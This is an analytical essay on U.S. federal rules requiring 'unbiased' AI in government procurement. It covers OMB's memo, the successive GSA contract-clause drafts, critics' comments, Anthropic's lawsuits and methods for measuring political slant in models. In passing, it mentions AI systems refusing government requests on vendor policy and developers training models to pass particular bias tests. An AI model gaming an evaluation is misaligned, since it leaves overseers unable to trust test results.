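Brookings' *Trump’s executive orders politicize AI* contrasts this with Trump's first term, when he accused social media platforms of silencing conservatives and threatened to regulate or close them. It calls the new standard a largely undefined "ideological filter" that raises serious First Amendment concerns. R Street's legal view fits the precedents better, if agencies apply the term only to the models they buy and don't use it to pressure vendors about anything else.

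### Anthropic's two lawsuits

The closest court test is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. In fall 2025 the department told Anthropic to lift its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly explained the refusal on February 26, 2026.

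The next day Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that his department would label it a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for vendors that might sabotage or subvert government systems. He also barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic. The formal designation was based on two statutes. Under one of them, challenges go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic sued both there and in California.

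On March 16, the ACLU and the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the D.C. Circuit to accept a brief supporting Anthropic. Their *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) and the attached brief are mostly about surveillance. The brief covers the phone-location and browsing data that agencies buy, what AI could find in it, and the gaps in American privacy law. It defends Anthropic's public advocacy as speech on a matter of public concern in only about three of its thirty pages.

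In one sentence of the brief that is relevant to purchasing rules, the ACLU and CDT complained that the department had "not merely declined to sign a deal" but had punished Anthropic for its stance. They did not dispute there that an agency may decline a deal, as it would with a model that failed the neutrality test.

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on August 27, 2026. To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would deter an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial reason for those actions. The government argued that a contract dispute involves no speech. Lin disagreed, citing *Vullo* among other cases.

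The government's memo had based the label largely on Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin noted that Anthropic's restrictions had been in place for two years, during which officials praised the company and gave it high security clearances. She thought the balancing test from *Umbehr* did not apply, because banning a company from every agency and from private deals with contractors goes far beyond managing a contract. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test too.

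Most of this reasoning does not apply to the procurement order, which sets the same term for all vendors and does not punish anyone for past statements. Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its AI vendor. She also distinguished a 2026 appeals decision that had rejected a union's retaliation claim against another executive order, because that order had a legitimate security purpose and no retaliatory language. The procurement order also has a stated purpose other than punishment, though its language is openly hostile to one set of ideas. A challenger would therefore probably need to argue viewpoint discrimination, and Lin did not decide Anthropic's claim on that point.

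The ruling would be more useful to a vendor if an agency used the neutrality term as a pretext. For example, if officials cancelled a contract over "woke" output a week after the company's chief executive criticized the president, a court could examine the timing and the officials' statements, as Lin did.

The D.C. Circuit voted two to one on September 25 to reject Anthropic's challenge to its "supply chain risk" designation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had not exceeded his authority under the statute or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On speech, the court reasoned that the designation came from the company's refusal of contract terms, according to the title of Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). If other courts follow this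 reasoning, a developer that turns down a neutrality term will struggle to claim that an agency penalized it for speaking.

The majority also held that a vendor can be a supply-chain risk without any hostile motive. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was concerned with subversive acts carried out by deception. CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the department could now use the statute to coerce its suppliers. That supports the first step in the ACLU's argument, since a defense vendor that insists on its own terms may now lose more than one contract.

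On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Lin's ruling also left open whether a company's choices about the use of its technology are themselves protected speech, as EFF's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) points out. FIRE, EFF, the Cato Institute and others had argued in their *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) that the First Amendment protects a developer's design choices. Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026) takes the opposite view and compares Anthropic to employers that objected to paying for contraception. Those employers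 relied mainly on a religious-freedom statute, because refusing to take part in something is not speech, even when done on principle.

Dorf on Law makes an exception for companies that object to creating words or images to order. A neutrality requirement comes closer to that exception than the surveillance dispute did, because it governs what a model writes. But a court would first have to decide whether a chatbot's answer expresses anything on the developer's behalf. If the answer is only a product, the order is an ordinary product specification.

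### The suit over research grants

The ACLU has directly challenged viewpoint screening in another field. In September 2026, it and four other organizations sued the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, on behalf of a group of researchers. According to the ACLU's announcement, NIH uses a list of 235 keywords, including "equity", "gender" and "climate change", to flag grants and applications. NIH ends or rejects some of the flagged projects and tells other researchers to remove the words if they want to keep their funding. Arghavan Salles, a Stanford physician who studies sexual harassment in medicine, said she could no longer describe her own research accurately.

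Olga Akselrod, the ACLU's senior counsel on the case, accepted that NIH can decide which topics to fund, within the limits of its statutes. She argued that it cannot reject projects because it expects them to express views the government dislikes. The same distinction would apply to AI contracts. An agency can ask for a model that is good at tax questions, but rejecting one for treating unconscious bias as real would be harder to justify.

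Even so, the researchers have a stronger case than an AI vendor would. They publish under their own names, so NIH cannot easily call their papers government speech, whereas the output of a chatbot on an agency's website is the agency's speech. The researchers also lost grants they already held, and can point to a list of words. And they argue that NIH broke statutes requiring it to award money on scientific merit, so they could win without a First Amendment ruling.

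## What did the ACLU and its allies ask for in the contract rules, and what changed?

The order's neutrality principle could not bind vendors until agencies wrote it into contracts, which took more than a year. The White House budget office told agencies in December 2025 what to ask of vendors. The General Services Administration (GSA) then published two drafts of a standard contract clause and issued a third version in September 2026. The ACLU joined others in opposing the first draft.

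### The White House memo

Russell Vought, the director of OMB, issued the guidance on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04; Vought, 2025) repeats both principles but leaves out the order's words "such as DEI", so it forbids models to favor "ideological dogmas" without naming any.

The memo relies mainly on disclosure. An agency that wants to buy an LLM must ask the vendor for four things:

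- the developer's policy on acceptable uses;
- a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested the product;
- tutorials or other guides for users;
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

Large developers already publish most of this. An agency can also ask for more, especially if the public will use the model, including system prompts, content filters, the results of bias tests, and any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of governments other than the U.S. federal government. Those would include changes made to comply with state as well as European laws on algorithmic discrimination.

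The memo doesn't require any model to pass a test, and Hickok (2026), writing in Lawfare, criticized it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. But Vought told agencies to make the relevant requirements "material to eligibility and payment", so that agencies can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The word "material" also matters under the False Claims Act, which can make a company pay triple damages for knowingly misleading the government about something material to payment.

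Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies. The memo exempts national security systems, though Vought encouraged agencies to apply it to those systems where practicable. The memo expires in December 2027 unless OMB extends it.

### GSA's first draft

GSA negotiates contracts that other agencies use to buy commercial software, so its standard terms affect much of the government. Its draft clause of March 6, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), mostly concerned the protection of government data, but one paragraph required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the two principles.

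This draft was stricter than the order. It applied to all AI systems, while the order covers only LLMs. It prohibited contractors from intentionally encoding ideological judgments but omitted the order's exception for judgments that a user prompts or can readily see. It let the government test a system at any time with its own benchmarks and keep those benchmarks secret. It also left out the reasonable period the order gives vendors to fix a violation before they owe decommissioning costs. GSA also put back the reference to DEI that Vought had left out.

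The same paragraph directed contractors to improve at detecting and reducing bias. Baker Botts' *GSA’s New AI Clause* warned that the government might treat a company's demographic bias testing as prohibited ideological content. Under that reading, a vendor that checked whether its screening tool rejected more women than men would comply with one part of the paragraph and violate another. The draft had no definition to rule out this hostile reading.

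### The civil-rights coalition's case

The fullest argument the ACLU has endorsed against the principles is a joint comment dated March 31, 2026. The National Fair Housing Alliance, which fights housing discrimination, led the comment. The other signers were the ACLU, the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, Color of Change, Government Information Watch and the United Church of Christ's Media Justice Ministry.

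In the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Response to GSA Draft AI Procurement Clause* (2026), the six groups accept that keeping AI from becoming a partisan weapon is a legitimate government goal, but they object to the methods in the draft clause.

Their first objection is that "ideological" is too broad. They cite a dictionary that defines it as based on a particular set of ideas or beliefs. By that definition, the clause would forbid a model from reflecting the president's own "America First" platform, or free speech, due process and equality before the law. A court would probably read the word more narrowly, since the draft refers to *manipulating* responses in favor of ideological *dogmas*. But the separate ban on encoding "partisan or ideological judgments" doesn't mention dogmas, and a contracting officer would apply the clause long before a judge reviewed it.

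The groups also point out that the draft condemns DEI without defining it. The order defines the term, but the draft clause didn't repeat that definition or refer to it. DEI commonly includes practices that civil-rights law permits or even requires. Disparate-impact analysis, for example, is part of a statute Congress passed. An employer may need to examine how a model handles race or sex, or traits that stand in for them, to find out whether it is breaking the law. This is the coalition's best argument, because it identifies a conflict between the clause and existing legal duties.

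The coalition's third, weaker argument is that the neutrality requirement is unenforceable because the draft also states that it "must not be construed to require retraining of the model". Developers shape much of a model's behavior in training, so a vendor that could not be made to retrain might be unable to remove a slant. But the sentence about retraining belongs to a different provision, which stops AI systems from refusing government requests because of a vendor's own policies. The neutrality paragraph has no such limit, and it covers how the contractor develops the system.

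The coalition asked GSA to replace the principles with a civil-rights compliance standard. Contractors would have to show that their systems, as the government uses them, comply with laws such as the Fair Housing Act, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Title VII. They would also have to pay for outside audits and give agencies the results.

Courts have interpreted those laws for decades, so a vendor could learn what they require much more easily than what counts as a dogma. An auditor could, for example, compare how often a hiring tool passes men and women. But a chatbot that writes glowing essays about one party and grudging ones about the other probably violates no civil-rights law, so the proposal would do little about the partisan use of AI that the coalition itself thought worth preventing.

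The coalition's other main objection was to a license letting the government use AI for "any lawful Government purpose", similar to the term that Anthropic had refused. The groups feared mass surveillance and argued that federal contract terms tend to spread into private business. They asked GSA to study that risk before finishing the clause. The ACLU had raised a similar "downstream" worry in its 2025 statement, but about speech instead of surveillance.

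### The separate comment by CDT and its partners

The Center for Democracy and Technology, EFF, EPIC and Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that works on democratic institutions, filed their own comment, *Request for Comment* (2026), on April 3. It focuses less on civil-rights law than on the political use of government contracts. It connects the draft to the president's order that agencies stop using Claude, and describes both as attempts to make AI companies serve the administration's goals.

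The four groups argued that the draft contradicted itself by demanding neutrality while naming one viewpoint as disfavored, so no company could comply with both parts. This overstates the problem, because a model that summarizes both sides of the debate over affirmative action satisfies both. But naming a single ideology points officials toward one kind of violation, and a vendor worried about its contract would have more reason to remove a slant toward DEI than a slant against it.

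They also wrote that ideological neutrality is "neither technically definable nor measurable". Several attempts to measure it suggest otherwise.

### Attempts to measure political slant

Vought's memo mentions testing models with paired prompts. For example, a tester asks a model for an essay in favor of stricter gun laws, then for one against them, and compares the results. The model has a slant if it argues one side well but fills the other essay with caveats.

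Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 such pairs on 150 topics. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95 percent for even-handedness, compared with 97 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 66 percent for Meta's Llama 4. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead used about 500 questions, some neutral and some politically loaded, and looked for signs of bias such as one-sided coverage or a model stating opinions as its own. OpenAI estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 of ChatGPT's real answers showed any political bias.

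The public sees more slant than that. In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. The participants, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral.

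Developers have since replaced those models, but the methods still work, so "not measurable" is too strong. However, the results depend heavily on the definition. OpenAI counted specific faults in its own product, while the political scientists recorded how ordinary readers perceived the answers. The two companies also designed their own tests and used AI models to grade the answers, so their scores warrant some caution.

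Equal treatment is also the wrong goal for some questions. It suits debates over gun laws but not the claim that vaccines cause autism, where the order's truth-seeking principle requires an unequal answer. Somebody has to decide which questions have two respectable sides, and that decision is often political. The tests also don't establish how much slant should lose a company its contract, such as whether a neutrality score of 89 percent is enough or whether it should be 95. Slant can be measured, but the critics were right that vendors could not know how to comply, because GSA's draft had no list of topics, no method and no passing score.

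### The second draft and the industry's objections

On June 17 GSA published a narrower draft. It covered only LLMs that process government data, with exceptions for those built into common products or incidental to a purchase. The draft dropped the license for any lawful purpose and, as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* pointed out, the reference to DEI.

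However, the neutrality terms got tougher in one respect. The draft said contractors "must ensure" that the developer followed the principles, rather than make "commercial efforts" as before. It also listed ways a contractor might wrongly introduce ideological judgments, including through the choice of training data.

The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small software companies, replied that every developer has to choose training data, since nobody can train a model on everything. It also objected that the government could keep its test methods secret until it was ending a contract based on them. It accepted that agencies had a reason for some secrecy, because developers could otherwise train a model to pass a particular test. It proposed that agencies publish a general description of the benchmarks when the parties sign the contract, and give vendors a fixed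 period to correct problems.

Many contractors sell access to models that other companies built. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, which represents federal contractors, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these resellers can't control the slant of the underlying model and shouldn't pay if an agency dislikes it. It added that no LLM can guarantee truthful answers, since all of them sometimes make things up, and proposed requiring "commercially reasonable efforts" instead.

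GSA received more than 75 comments in this round. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that the software company Palantir asked the agency to withdraw the rule, claiming that GSA had no authority to make a government-wide rule. The chipmaker Nvidia worried that the clause would shut out open models, whose publishers often have no dealings with the government and never see its data.

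These companies were mainly protecting themselves from costs and liability. They did not argue that the clause endangered civil rights, and most of their objections would apply equally to a vague rule with left-wing aims.

### The final wording

GSA issued the third version on September 28 as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect without formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use it immediately and were required to use it from October 19. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that GSA had removed the ban on embedding partisan or ideological judgments and most mentions of the Unbiased AI Principles.

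| | March 6 draft | June 17 draft | Version issued September 28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All AI systems | LLMs that process government data, with exceptions | LLM products the government buys |
| Contractor's duty | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | "Must ensure" both principles | "Reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity |
| Neutrality | No favoring "ideological dogmas such as Diversity, Equity, Inclusion" | No favoring "ideological dogmas" | Removed |
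| Suspension of use | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Decommissioning costs | No cap | Cap set by the contracting officer | At most 25% of the affected order |

The remaining language is mostly a softer version of the truth-seeking principle. But the government still "reserves the right" to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase from the March draft. The word "unsolicited" gives vendors some protection, much like the order's exception for judgments that users prompt. It is less clear how the term applies when someone asks why women earn less than men and the model mentions discrimination.

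Corynne McSherry, EFF's legal director, feared that officials could use the phrase to reject a vendor over content they chose to call ideological. *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026) also reports that contractors must still hand over documents and testing methods related to the "unbiased AI principles" on request, although GSA deleted the list of principles.

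Because the duty of neutrality is gone, a vendor might no longer be in breach if its model fails an ideology test. The government can still suspend the model, and it no longer has to lift the suspension once the vendor fixes the problem. Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at CDT, thought this left officials "a little bit of room" to pressure a vendor, but far less than the earlier drafts had.

### Who deserves the credit?

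The ACLU and its partners got part of what they wanted. The final clause dropped the license for any lawful purpose, the reference to DEI and the neutrality requirement. But Will's account of the clause includes no civil-rights compliance standard, which the coalition had proposed as a replacement.

The timing makes it hard to give the ACLU much credit. GSA removed the reference to DEI after the first round of comments, when the ACLU's coalition, CDT's group and the industry had all criticized the draft. Vought had left the same reference out of his memo three months before the first draft came out, so GSA may have been matching the White House's guidance. The Professional Services Council's *PSC Statement on GSA AI Clause Comments* (2026) credited the June changes to "real engagement with industry", though the council, a contractors' association, had an interest in saying so.

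The neutrality requirement remained until after the second round of comments, in which the ACLU does not appear to have taken part. EPIC (2026) announced a joint letter with CDT, EFF and Upturn, a group that studies technology and inequality, asking GSA to remove the principles from the June draft, but the ACLU did not sign it. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Comment Letters*, a list that runs to October, includes no second letter on the clause. The ACLU may have filed its own comment among the more than 75, but Will's reports don't mention one. The new "reasonable efforts" wording is closest to what the contractors had requested.

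The ACLU also does not appear to have sued over the order. Its related court work in 2026 concerned Anthropic and the research grants. A lawsuit would need a plaintiff whom the order had harmed, most obviously a vendor that lost a contract because its model wasn't neutral. No such loss seems to have become public.

### The Pentagon's templates

GSA could change its own clause but not the order. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement-law scholar at George Washington University, welcomed the new wording with "Hallelujah" but noted that agencies must still buy only models that follow the principles. Under Vought's memo, they must also put requirements about the principles in their contracts, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add its own terms.

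The Pentagon has prepared such terms. On October 20, the day after GSA's clause became mandatory, its head of contracting policy, John Tenaglia, sent guidance to the military's buying offices. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia called compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplied three templates. Offices use the first to choose which documents to require, the second to tell bidders what to submit, and the third as language for the contract.

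Offices can adapt the templates to the risks of each purchase, and one attachment repeats Vought's advice that resellers will have less information than developers. Tenaglia wrote that the templates would help staff "document, solicit, and enforce" the principles. A company could therefore have no duty of neutrality when it sells a model under GSA's clause but have that duty under a contract with the Army.
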